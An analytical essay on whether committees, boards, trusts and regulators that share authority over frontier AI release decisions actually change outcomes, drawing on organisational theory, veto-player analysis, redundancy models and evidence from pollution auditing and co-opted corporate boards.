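# When Changing Who Decides Changes What Is Decided About AI Risk

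## What it means for a safeguard to change a decision

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, regularly decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. Some of these decisions risk catastrophe, because the model might help someone build a biological weapon or its operators might lose control of it. When critics doubt a company's judgement, the company often replies that a board committee, a trust, an outside evaluator or a government agency now also has a say. An authority-shifting safeguard is a rule that gives a person or body other than the company's management a say over a risky decision.

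Suppose a developer has finished a model that can find and exploit flaws in computer networks. Its safety team estimates a 2 per cent chance that releasing the model leads to disaster, and a rival plans to release something similar within a month. If management decides alone, the chief executive weighs that risk against losing the lead and releases the model. Suppose instead that a committee of three directors must consent to any release, and that it reads the same report. If its members find a 2 per cent risk tolerable, they consent, and the model is released on the same day with the same risk. If they will accept no more than 1 per cent, the model is not released until the engineers reduce the risk to that level.

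Management is the first decider, who would make the decision if the safeguard did not exist. The committee is the second decider. A safeguard is relocating when it changes who decides but not what they decide, and outcome-changing when it changes the outcome of some risky decisions. An outsider cannot tell from the committee's charter which kind of safeguard it is.

### Six powers, from weak to strong

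A second decider can have a little influence or a lot. The table ranks the powers a second decider usually has by how far each can ultimately bind management.

| Power | What the holder can do | What management can still do |
|---|---|---|
| To be told | Read the plan or the test results | Go ahead at once |
| To advise | State an objection that management has to hear | Go ahead after hearing it |
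| To delay | Hold up the act for a fixed time | Go ahead when the time runs out |
| To veto | Stop the act | Change the plan, or look for a way round the refusal |
| To appoint and dismiss | Replace the people who decide | Decide as it likes until the replacements arrive |
| To sue | Ask a court to order or forbid the act | Decide as it likes until the court rules |

The powers do not rank in the same order by speed. A veto stops Tuesday's release, but dismissing the chief executive on Friday is too late to stop it, and a lawsuit may take years. Suing also requires standing, the legal right to ask a court to enforce a duty. Someone without standing does not belong in the bottom row, however exposed they are to the risk.

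In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to prevent or interrupt an act while that can still alter the outcome. The ability to warn, audit or recommend falls short of this. They observe that independent evaluators of AI models can currently look and warn but not stop an act. The distinction is useful when reading charters, but it is too strict as a test of whether a safeguard changes a decision, since a chief executive who respects an adviser may drop a plan on the adviser's word. A committee with a veto may also never want to use it.

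### The counterfactual test

A safeguard changes outcomes if at least one of the risky decisions a firm faces over some period comes out differently than it would have if management had decided alone. The period has to be long enough to include hard cases. A committee that approves nine harmless releases and then refuses a dangerous tenth has done its job, even though it changed none of the first nine decisions. A committee can also pass this test by blocking safe releases, so passing does not show that the safeguard did any good.

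Nobody observes what would have been decided without the safeguard. Counting refusals is the obvious substitute, but it can overstate or understate the safeguard's effect. A refusal shows little if management had already lost interest in the plan. An absence of refusals also shows little, because managers anticipate the committee's decisions. If they know that its limit is 1 per cent, they will not send it a plan at 2 per cent. They will spend another month on the model, or remove its riskiest feature, and submit something that passes. The safeguard's whole effect is then on which plans managers submit, and the minutes record only unanimous approval.

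Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how many decisions changed after a challenge but before anyone needed to stop anything, which they consider more informative than the number of stops. They also regard a stop that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact". Both suggestions help, but the published figure would still miss plans that managers abandoned before anyone challenged them. An investigator would need early drafts, internal messages or staff testimony to find those. There can also be indirect evidence, because managers drop plans in anticipation of a refusal only if they believe one could come. If a committee has never refused a plan or run a drill, and no one can point to a plan that changed because of it, it is more likely that the committee makes no difference than that managers are anticipating its refusals.

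### Formal and real authority

A committee with the power to refuse may still approve every proposal it receives. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why by separating formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Its model has a principal, such as a board of directors, and an agent, such as the company's managers. The agent looks into several possible projects and recommends one. Each side can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. In the simplest version, the two prefer the same project with probability *α*.

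A principal who has learned the facts picks the project she likes best. If she hasn't, she might pick something worse on her own, so she does best to approve what a well-informed agent proposes. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, even though every decision formally belongs to the principal.

The same set-up gives a measure of how much the right to decide matters. If each side's effort is held fixed, moving that right from the agent to the principal changes the result only when both know the facts and still disagree, which happens with probability *E* × *e* × (1 − *α*). If, for illustration, managers understand nine projects in ten, the board masters one in five, and the two would disagree three times in ten, the board's right to decide changes about five decisions in a hundred (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.054). Doubling the share of projects the board masters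 would double that number, but a more strongly worded charter would not change it if the board knew no more than before.

In this theory, real authority shifts to the agent when the principal has too many matters to follow, when a decision is too urgent to investigate properly, or when several superiors must agree before any of them can intervene. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who get involved only when they receive the annual report, by which time they usually have to approve it. A drawback of formal authority is that agents who expect the principal to overrule them put less effort into finding things out, and they may also pass on less of what they know if the two sides want sufficiently different things. A veto over model releases could therefore leave both deciders less informed.

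The argument rests on an assumption that may not hold for AI. The ignorant principal approves the agent's favourite project because it is, on average, good for her too. A committee may instead believe that an unexamined release does more harm than good in expectation, which gives it good reason to refuse until someone shows otherwise. Ignorance produces a rubber stamp only when combined with trust, and a committee that refuses by default can use its ignorance to press managers to explain themselves.

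### Structures that organisations keep apart from the work

Aghion and Tirole's board would like to choose well but lacks the knowledge. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) describe a different way for a committee to have no effect. They argue that organisations adopt offices, programmes and procedures that the law, the professions and public opinion treat as marks of a properly run organisation, because these bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they work. Since these structures often interfere with the actual work, organisations let the work depart from them, and rely on confidence and good faith instead of inspecting it. For example, organisations added safety and pollution programmes as these subjects became public issues and professions grew up around them.

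The directors on a ceremonial committee may prepare carefully and think that their meetings matter. Better information would help a board that wants to use its power, but a ceremonial committee would just file the extra reports, so it needs a different remedy. The theory is indirect evidence about AI developers. It gives a reason to expect that the existence of a safety committee reveals little about its effect, but it doesn't show that safety committees have no effect.

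### Where to look, and for what

People have tried second deciders for much longer outside AI, and the evidence comes from three families of examples.

Two-person rules require two people to act before something dangerous or irreversible can happen. Armed forces apply them to nuclear weapons, and hospitals have a second nurse check certain high-risk drugs.

Independent safety regulators are public bodies with legal power over an industry. A nuclear regulator can withhold a reactor's licence and an aviation regulator can ground an aircraft, whatever the operator's own engineers think.

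The boards of AI developers are the newest family. OpenAI and Anthropic gave their boards unusual freedom to put other aims above profit. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) argues that this weakened shareholders but left both companies open to pressure from staff with a stake in future profits and from large technology firms that are both investors and suppliers. Its main example is OpenAI's 2023 dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, which Microsoft and the company's employees reversed.

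Four conditions recur across these cases. The second decider needs different incentives from management, or it will want the same thing. It needs information, or it will have to take management's word. Its refusal must come before the point of no return, after which refusing can no longer prevent the harm. The refusal must also be enforced, or management may override it by reversing it, replacing the people who made it or abolishing their power. Rosenbacke and colleagues list nearly the same conditions: information, authority, independence and time.

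### How many developers have board-level oversight

Few developers promise in writing that a safeguard will change a decision. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) examined the twelve companies that had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework and had then done so. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it will identify and limit catastrophic risks. The researchers scored each framework from 0 per cent (no mention) to 100 per cent (exemplary) on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. Firm commitments earned more than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

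Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The median governance score was 20 per cent. For having a board-level risk committee, OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver each received 90 per cent, Anthropic 25, and the other nine companies 10 or less. Only Anthropic described a clear oversight body outside the board, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which earned 75 per cent; ten companies scored zero on that criterion. Executives typically have final authority. Even OpenAI's framework makes leadership "responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks", though the company's board may reverse them.

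These scores are for documents, and Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may do more or less than it publishes. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the model card that its framework had led readers to expect. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A single mark can mean little, as in the case of Naver, whose framework came second from last overall. A board that makes the final decision but has few defined thresholds and thin reporting has formal authority but little to exercise it on.

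The scores are also out of date, since they cover Anthropic's May 2025 policy, and the February 2026 replacement dropped the company's commitment to pause on its own. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of grades from outside reviewers, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided such pledges. Its grades for governance and accountability, a broader category than board oversight, ranged from one B to four Fs across nine companies. The index uses a different method, so the two sets of marks do not form a trend, but neither supports assuming that a typical developer has a second decider with real power.

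### Whether a safeguard lessens blame

A developer that releases a dangerous model imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and it may cite its committee as a reason it deserves less blame. On one view, the committee lessens the blame only if it reduces the risk. Having three more people approve the release does not make someone who faces a 2 per cent chance of disaster any safer. A relocating safeguard may even make matters worse by giving the developer cover. Meyer and Rowan noted that following accepted procedures makes an organization look responsible and helps protect it from claims of negligence, whether or not the procedures work.

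On the other view, blame depends on what the firm tried to do with the knowledge it had. A company that gives a veto to directors whose votes it cannot predict has behaved better than one that kept all the power, even if the directors agree with it and both companies release the same model. Rosenbacke and colleagues tend toward this view when they say that a review should judge the decision and not its outcome, so that the record can be used to defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly. But they add that putting a name on the record serves no real purpose if the record cannot change anything.

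The two views are closer than they look if one measures the reduction in risk when the firm sets up the safeguard. Directors with unpredictable votes did lower the expected risk at that point, because they might have refused. The remaining disagreement is about a safeguard that the firm sincerely believed in but that could never have worked. In that case, good faith seems to excuse the firm only to the extent that it tried to find out whether the safeguard would work. A company can learn in an afternoon whether its committee sees the test results before or after the release, and a company that never asked has a weak claim to have made an honest mistake. Good faith also affects only blame. Whether the company may impose a 2 per cent chance of disaster on other people is a separate question, because the committee's sincerity does not reduce that chance.

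## How to work out what a second decider would change

To work out whether a new committee would change any of its decisions, a company can start by estimating which releases management would approve alone, which of those the committee would refuse, how many refusals would take effect, and how rivals would respond. The numbers in the following example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

### Where two deciders disagree

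Suppose a decider gains *G* from releasing a model, loses *L* if there is a disaster, and neither gains nor loses by holding the model back. If the probability of disaster is *p*, the release is worth *G* − *pL* to the decider, who approves it as long as *p* is below *G*/*L*. That ratio is the decider's approval threshold.

Gain and loss are measured as the decider feels them, which may differ a lot from society's gain and loss. Managers who own shares and want to beat a rival might put the gain at 2 and the loss at 20, which gives them a threshold of 10 per cent. Directors who own no shares might put the gain at 1 and, because they think more about harm to outsiders, the loss at 50, which gives them a threshold of 2 per cent. Only the ratio matters, not the units. If a disaster would also wipe out the gain, the threshold becomes *G*/(*G* + *L*), which lowers the managers' threshold from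 10 per cent to 9.1 per cent.

Over several years the company's engineers propose 100 releases with three levels of risk.

| Risk of disaster per release | Releases proposed | Management alone | Management and committee together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | Releases 70 | Release 70 |
| 5% | 20 | Releases 20 | Release none |
| 15% | 10 | Releases none | Release none |
| Expected disasters | | 1.7 | 0.7 |

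If management decides alone, the company releases 90 models, and the expected number of disasters, meaning the average over many repetitions, is 1.7 (70 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.05). If the committee must also approve, the company releases 70 models and the expected number is 0.7. The committee therefore changes 20 decisions and reduces the expected number of disasters by one.

A committee changes decisions only on proposals whose risk lies between its threshold and management's. A committee with a threshold of 8 per cent is stricter than management, but it changes nothing here, because no proposal carries a risk between 8 and 10 per cent. Judging how much a committee's strictness matters therefore requires knowing what kind of proposals it will receive.

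Disagreement about the facts has the same effect as disagreement about values. A committee that shares management's 10 per cent threshold will refuse releases that management puts at 5 per cent risk if it believes the true risk is three times as high. Its members don't have to care more about disaster than management does, but they do need a reason to read the evidence differently, and their reading has to be correct.

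A project often continues after a refusal. If the engineers work on the 20 refused models until each carries a 1 per cent risk, the company eventually releases 90 models and can expect 0.9 disasters. The committee then averts 0.8 of a disaster instead of 1, and its refusals delay products instead of cancelling them.

None of this shows who is right about the 20 disputed releases. Each is worth 1 by management's figures (2 − 0.05 × 20) and −1.5 by the committee's (1 − 0.05 × 50). People outside the company would bear most of the loss and get little of the gain, so they might want a lower threshold than either.

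### How many refusals take effect

So far the committee has known every risk, refused in time and got its way. Suppose instead that it learns the true risk of a proposal with probability 0.6. When it does, its refusal arrives before the point of no return with probability 0.5. When a refusal is both informed and in time, management fails to override it with probability 0.7. Multiplying the three gives 0.21, so the committee changes about 4 of the 20 decisions it wanted to change. The expected number of disasters falls by 0.21 to 1.49, which is much closer to the 1.7 expected with no committee than to the 0.7 that seemed possible under the charter.

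The company has to estimate each probability using only the cases that got past the previous step. For example, a committee may hear about most proposals months ahead but learn of the worst risks only in the week of the launch, because that is when the last tests finish. Its average notice across all proposals would then overstate the notice it has in the cases where it knows enough to refuse, which is the figure the company needs.

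Because the probabilities multiply, one low probability keeps the result low even if the others are high. With all three at 0.9, the committee would change about 15 of the 20 decisions. If the chance of a timely refusal fell to 0.1, it would change fewer than 2, and perfect information and perfect enforcement would only bring that up to 2. A company with such a committee would waste money on better briefings. Incentives enter the calculation earlier, because they determine how many decisions the committee wants to change. If it wants to change none, the result is zero whatever the three probabilities are.

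The calculation also assumes that a committee without the facts approves the release. If it instead refused whenever it lacked the facts, and its chances of acting in time and prevailing stayed the same, it would stop 7 of the 20 risky releases instead of 4. It would also block about 10 of the 70 releases that carry a 1 per cent risk, which it would have approved if it had known the facts.

### What happens when both deciders make mistakes

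Deciders estimate risk from test results, which they sometimes misread. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of combining fallible judgements. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both levels approve it, while in a polyarchy either of two units can approve it alone. A hierarchy lets through fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but rejects more good ones. A rule that management and a committee must both approve a release is a hierarchy in this sense.

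Suppose each of two checkers passes an unsafe system 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both pass it 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). In general, if each errs with probability *q* and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, both err with probability *q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*). The same formula can be used to work out how many more safe systems the second check would block. If each checker wrongly blocks 10 per cent of safe systems, a rule that both must approve will block more than 10 per cent, unless they always make the same mistakes.

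| Correlation between errors | Both pass an unsafe system | At least one blocks a safe system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% |

Whether a second checker is worth adding depends on how many systems are unsafe. If 10 in 100 are, a single checker passes 2 unsafe systems and blocks 9 safe ones. Two independent checkers pass 0.4 and block 17.1. The extra checker stops 1.6 unsafe systems and blocks 8.1 more safe ones, or about five safe systems for each unsafe one. It is worth adding if releasing an unsafe system does more than five times as much harm as blocking a safe one, which is easy to believe when the harm is a catastrophe. At a correlation of 0.5, the extra checker stops half as many unsafe systems and blocks half as many additional safe ones, so the ratio stays the same. At a correlation of 1, it takes up time without changing any decisions.

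Engineers call a fault that defeats several safeguards at once a common-mode error. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding security forces at nuclear sites can increase the risks they are meant to reduce, and gave common-mode error as one of three reasons. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a generic security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error, but a simulation can show only that a mechanism is possible, not how often it operates.

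At an AI developer, the obvious source of shared error is that management and the committee read the same test report. If the tests missed a dangerous capability, both will approve the model, however careful and independent-minded they are. Another director on the committee would read the same report, so a separate team running different tests would do more to reduce the correlation between management's errors and the committee's.

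### Adding a decider and replacing one

Joint approval leaves management free to refuse a release, so adding a committee can shorten the list of models the company releases but can't lengthen it. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, makes the general point about governments and legislatures. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. A change can happen only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo, so adding a veto player either shrinks the set of possible changes or leaves it the same.

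The set stays the same when the newcomer's preferences lie between those of existing veto players. Tsebelis calls such a newcomer "absorbed". Among deciders with approval thresholds, the lowest threshold determines the decision. If a regulator with a threshold of 5 per cent joined management at 10 per cent and the committee at 2 per cent, it would have to sign every release but would not change which releases were approved.

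Replacing a decider can increase the expected number of disasters. Suppose a government agency takes over the decision from management and accepts risks of up to 20 per cent because it wants to stay ahead of a foreign state. It releases all 100 models and can expect 3.2 disasters, nearly twice as many as under management. If management still had to agree to each release, the agency would change nothing. When a company announces that its board now makes the final decision, an outsider therefore needs to know whether management can still refuse a release that the board wants.

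If either decider can veto a change, the status quo continues whenever they disagree. Before a release, that is usually the safe outcome, because the model stays inside the company. After a release, it means the model stays in use, and a charter that required the committee's consent to any major change would let the committee block a withdrawal. Tsebelis observes that whether people should want many veto players depends on whether they like the status quo. For an emergency shutdown, it makes more sense to let either decider act alone, as in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy. If each misses 20 per cent of emergencies and their errors are independent, both will miss the same emergency only 4 per cent of the time, but there will be more false alarms.

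The number of veto players can also fall. When President Mitterrand refused to sign ordinances that France's right-wing parliamentary majority wanted, the majority introduced the same measures as ordinary bills, which he could not veto. In the terms used here, that was an override, and his refusal did little more than delay the measures.

Voting rules set a committee's threshold too. If three directors would accept risks of up to 1, 2 and 8 per cent, the committee's threshold is 2 per cent when two votes are enough and 1 per cent when all three must agree. Absence can have the same effect as a stricter rule. If the most lenient director is away and approval still takes two votes, both of the others must agree and the threshold falls to 1 per cent. In Tsebelis's parliamentary example, a majority of all members amounts to two thirds of those present when a quarter stay away.

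The opposite danger is giving too many people a veto. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, point out that when any member of a group can spoil a project, the member with the most pessimistic estimate decides whether it goes ahead, even if everyone means well. If five directors each hold a veto and each wrongly blocks a safe system 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the committee blocks 41 per cent of safe systems.

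### When management relaxes

In the worked example, management still rejects the ten proposals with a 15 per cent risk. But management may become less careful once it knows that a committee will also review the proposals. Sagan's other two mechanisms describe this. In social shirking, people put in less effort because others share the job, and in overcompensation they take greater risks because they feel protected.

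A small amount of either can cancel a weak committee's benefit. Suppose management sends two of the ten most dangerous proposals to the committee instead of rejecting them. The committee's refusals take effect 21 per cent of the time, so on average 1.58 of the two models get out, adding 0.24 expected disasters. That is slightly more than the 0.21 that the committee averts elsewhere. Sending all ten adds nearly 1.2. The damage comes from management believing it has more protection than it does, since a committee whose refusals always took effect would stop all ten.

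*Redundancy and Reliability* reaches a similar conclusion using a formal model of teams that monitor something together. Each new member leads all the others to put in less effort, which can make the whole system less reliable, depending on how much the members save by relaxing.

Two checkers can do better than one even if each is less careful than a lone checker would be. If a lone checker misses 20 per cent of unsafe systems, two independent checkers do better until each misses about 45 per cent (0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.2). If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they do better only until each misses about 31 per cent. A moderate drop in effort is therefore tolerable if the checkers' errors are mostly independent, but much less so if they rely on the same evidence.

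Experiments suggest that the drop in effort is often moderate. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to search simulated mammograms for rare targets, either alone or as one of two inspectors working in sequence. When the later inspector could not see the earlier one's marks, neither reduced their effort. In another experiment, the later inspectors saw marks from a scripted partner. They spent about 7 seconds on each image, compared with 9 for those who went first, but not significantly less time than people working alone. In the final round, pairs found about 6 of the 9 targets, and people working alone found about 3.

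The people who went first, who correspond to management, did not slacken in either experiment. For the experiment with visible marks, Cymek attributes this to their knowing that someone would see how well they had done. A committee might get the same benefit by returning poor submissions and explaining why. The comparison with a company is loose, however. The participants were looking for visible marks under time pressure and had nothing to gain from missing a target, whereas managers gain from a release. Cymek also reports earlier experiments in which pairs who monitored an automated plant at the same time relaxed so much that they checked no more than one person would have. Field studies of double-checking have had mixed results.

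Sagan and Bunn had much the same argument about guards at nuclear plants. Bunn's reply, *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, added more ways that extra guards might weaken security and cited interviews suggesting that these problems had occurred at some American plants after 2001. He still concluded that such arguments are a reason to think carefully about how many guards to have, and that they do not rule out a substantial benefit from adding more. A similar conclusion seems right for committees. A company has to estimate the harm from relaxation, which is greatest where managers trust a safeguard that rarely works.

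### When a rival releases the same thing

A refusal does less good if another company releases an equivalent system. This can happen even when every company means well, a problem Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. In their model, each of *N* actors estimates a project's true value with a random error. If a single actor wrongly judges a harmful project to be beneficial with probability *q*, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. In one of their examples, *q* is about 16 per cent, and with four actors the chance that someone goes ahead is about one half.

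AI developers differ from the model in two ways, with opposite effects on the danger. They want revenue as well as the common good, so a release is more likely than the formula implies. But they also read much of the same research and watch each other's products, so their errors are correlated and additional companies add less to the danger. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes how harmful acting alone usually is, and quotes the original paper's admission that history does not clearly support its advice to hold back. That affects whether to defer to others, but a committee that has correctly refused to release a dangerous AI model still has to worry about who will release the next one.

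In the worked example, suppose that each refusal has a 50 per cent chance of leading a rival to release an equally risky system. Half of the averted risk returns, and the committee's benefit falls from 0.21 expected disasters to about 0.1. If the rival's system were twice as risky because the rival took less care, the benefit would disappear.

The value of refusing to release a model depends on how the disaster would come about. If the danger is that criminals will use the model to build a weapon, one available model may be all they need, in which case refusing to release another achieves little. If the danger is that a company loses control of its own system, each additional system adds risk. A rival's release then cancels the benefit of refusing only if the refusal prompted that release. Delay may also help, for instance by giving software companies six more months to repair the flaws that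 a hacking model would exploit.

The committee's vote can also depend on what it expects rivals to do. If it believes that each disaster it prevents will be replaced by an equivalent one elsewhere with probability *s*, refusing avoids only a fraction 1 − *s* of the expected loss, and its approval threshold rises to *G*/((1 − *s*)*L*). At *s* = 0.5 the threshold goes from 2 to 4 per cent, and the committee still refuses the 5 per cent releases. Once *s* exceeds 0.6 it approves them. A committee can therefore stop changing decisions, even with its independence, information and veto intact, because it has come to believe that rivals make refusal pointless. Management has an interest in encouraging that belief. A regulator with authority over every competitor could refuse without this worry, at least within its own borders.

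### Reading the record

A company's records can replace some of the invented numbers, but the number of vetoes is a poor starting point because managers hold back plans they expect the committee to refuse. The records can therefore show zero vetoes whether or not the committee reduces risk. If the committee's threshold is 2 per cent, managers might have the engineers reduce the risk from each of the 20 disputed models to 1 per cent before submitting them, which would prevent 0.8 expected disasters. If the threshold is 8 per cent, managers would submit the same models unchanged, and the committee would prevent no disasters.

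Tsebelis's analysis of agenda control explains the result. Whoever makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer chooses the option they like best from those the other side will accept, so refusals occur mainly when they misjudge what the other side will accept. Many refusals can be a bad sign. If management stopped screening out its ten most dangerous proposals, the committee's effective refusals would rise from about 4 to about 6, while the expected number of disasters would rise from 1.49 to nearly 2.7. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly note that frequent stops may come from a vigilant supervisor or from poor control earlier in the process. The reasons for each stop are therefore more informative than the total.

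Other entries in the record can show more, provided that someone checks the innocent explanations.

| Entry | What it may show | What would make it empty |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal changed after a challenge | The public got a safer model than management had proposed | The engineers had already planned the change |
| Delay | The engineers had time to find and repair a fault | They released the same model later |
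| Withdrawal | Management gave up a plan that it expected the committee to refuse | The plan had already failed commercially |
| Override | The committee disagreed and said so | Nothing, but its refusal had no effect on the outcome |

Measuring the effect of a delay, such as those OpenAI's safety committee has requested, requires comparing the model before and after it. Overrides are embarrassing, but they help estimate how often a refusal holds. If management overrode three of ten timely refusals, the chance that one holds is about 0.7, although ten cases are too few for much confidence. Dates help establish whether an objection came early enough to matter. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company may log a real objection only after the decision, so its record shows that someone listened but not that the objection could have changed anything.

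A second decider's weaker powers matter as well as its veto. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that bank supervisors use their milder measures a thousand times for every use of the strongest. A supervisor who has never closed a bank may therefore have changed a lot through letters and warnings. They give Credit Suisse as the exception. The Swiss supervisor FINMA raised concerns for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

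They propose that any company claiming someone can stop it should give an answer with four parts. The answer should name the person who is responsible for the decision, because nobody can question a committee or a job title afterwards. It should give the date the arrangement took effect or will take effect. It should include a number that someone else can measure, such as how long the checks took. It should also describe a stop that someone has used or has tested under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened. They would treat an answer missing any of these parts as a failure to answer.

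This is a sensible minimum, though three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions and so have an interest in the matter. A drill can test whether a refusal would arrive in time and whether staff would obey it, but not whether the committee would ever want to refuse. A committee with an 8 per cent threshold could name its chair, give its starting date, publish its review times and pass a drill every year without changing any of the 100 decisions.

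To find out what a second decider would change, a company could have management and the committee each write down their decision on every proposal before seeing the other's. The share of proposals on which they differ would be a direct estimate of how often the committee wants a different decision, including disagreements that now disappear in discussion. Cymek describes how airport scanners insert images of fake weapons among real luggage to keep screeners alert. Similarly, an outside body could occasionally submit a realistic but fictitious release with a serious flaw in its test results and see whether the committee refuses it.

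## Checking the incentives: who appoints, pays and can dismiss the decider

A committee will change nothing if its members never want to refuse a release. They will probably call themselves independent, and most will believe it, so their incentives are better evidence than what they say. Five questions cover most of these incentives, and charters, contracts and public filings usually contain the answers.

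| Question | Answers that predict management's threshold | Answers that predict a different one |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the decider? | The chief executive, or directors who owe their seats to the chief executive | An outside body, or a random draw from a list of qualified people |
| Who pays? | The company, which can stop paying | A fund or levy to which the company must contribute whatever the decision |
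| Who can dismiss the decider? | The company, at any time | Nobody before a fixed term ends, except for misconduct |
| What does the decider gain from a yes? | Shares, repeat business or a later job in the industry | Nothing that depends on the answer |
| What does the decider suffer if harm follows? | Little, or blame that someone else will take | Loss of money, reputation or licence |

Pay and dismissal matter because they change what a decider gains by approving. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 50, the directors in the earlier example approved risks of up to 2 per cent. Suppose a director values her seat at 6 and thinks, even though nobody has threatened her, that a refusal gives her an even chance of losing it. Approval now also spares her an expected loss of 3, so her gain rises to 4 and her threshold to 8 per cent (4 ÷ 50), and she approves all 20 of the releases she would otherwise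 have refused.

Selection can have the same effect without any pressure. If a chief executive appoints people with a relaxed view of the danger, the committee will have a high threshold, and secure tenure will then protect that view.

Some of these answers are less predictive than they seem. Money from a regulated company is harmless if the company cannot withhold it. American reactor owners, for example, fund most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget through fees required by law, and an owner who dislikes a ruling cannot switch to another regulator. A different threshold may also be higher, as the government agency's was in the earlier example.

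### Auditors whom the polluter hires

The best evidence that these arrangements change decisions comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996 Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate over a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements.

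The sample was all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four parts. They chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

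Under the old system, the auditors' reports were very unreliable. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants were above the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59 per cent were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent.

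Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. This is strong evidence that the arrangements mattered more than the auditors' honesty. A company that replaced an accommodating auditor with an honest one, but kept choosing and paying the auditor, might see little change.

Plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The drop came from the dirtiest plants and was nearly all in water pollution. Capping a few extreme readings in the comparison group reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened to close plants, or cut off their electricity, in over 70 per cent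 of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where the excess was under half the limit. The auditors had no veto, so their honest reports changed plants' behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot show what each would have done alone. Pay for accuracy has the best separate evidence. When it began, the pollution auditors reported at the treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, although something else could have changed at the same time. The repeat visits may also have mattered, because auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after the colleges had checked one of their clients. Random assignment and the central pool have no separate evidence. The case for them rests on the reasoning that a partial reform leaves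 loopholes. An auditor who needs the plant's business next year has a reason to be lenient even if someone checks the readings, and an auditor whom nobody checks can keep a higher fee and still invent the numbers.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. Their study covered two years, and the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors over a longer period. In every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor. The same problem had undermined India's environmental impact assessments. A former environment minister complained that "the person who is putting up the project will be preparing the report."

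### Directors whom the chief executive chose

No researcher has assigned company directors at random, so the evidence about boards is weaker. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) define co-opted directors as those who joined the board after the chief executive took office. They found that as the co-opted share of a board rises, the chief executive's job depends less on the company's performance, pay rises without a matching increase in its link to results, and investment rises. The share of directors who were both independent and in place before the chief executive explained the quality of monitoring better than the usual count of independent directors. Stock-exchange rules treat directors as independent if they have no significant business or family tie to the company, regardless of who chose them.

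*Not clawing the hand that feeds you* studies the adoption of clawbacks, which let a company recover pay that an executive should not have received. Boards with more co-opted directors were less likely to adopt them. The gap was wider when a co-opted director sat on the pay committee and when the company was more likely to have to use the clawback. Co-opted directors thus seem to have been most protective where the chief executive stood to lose pay.

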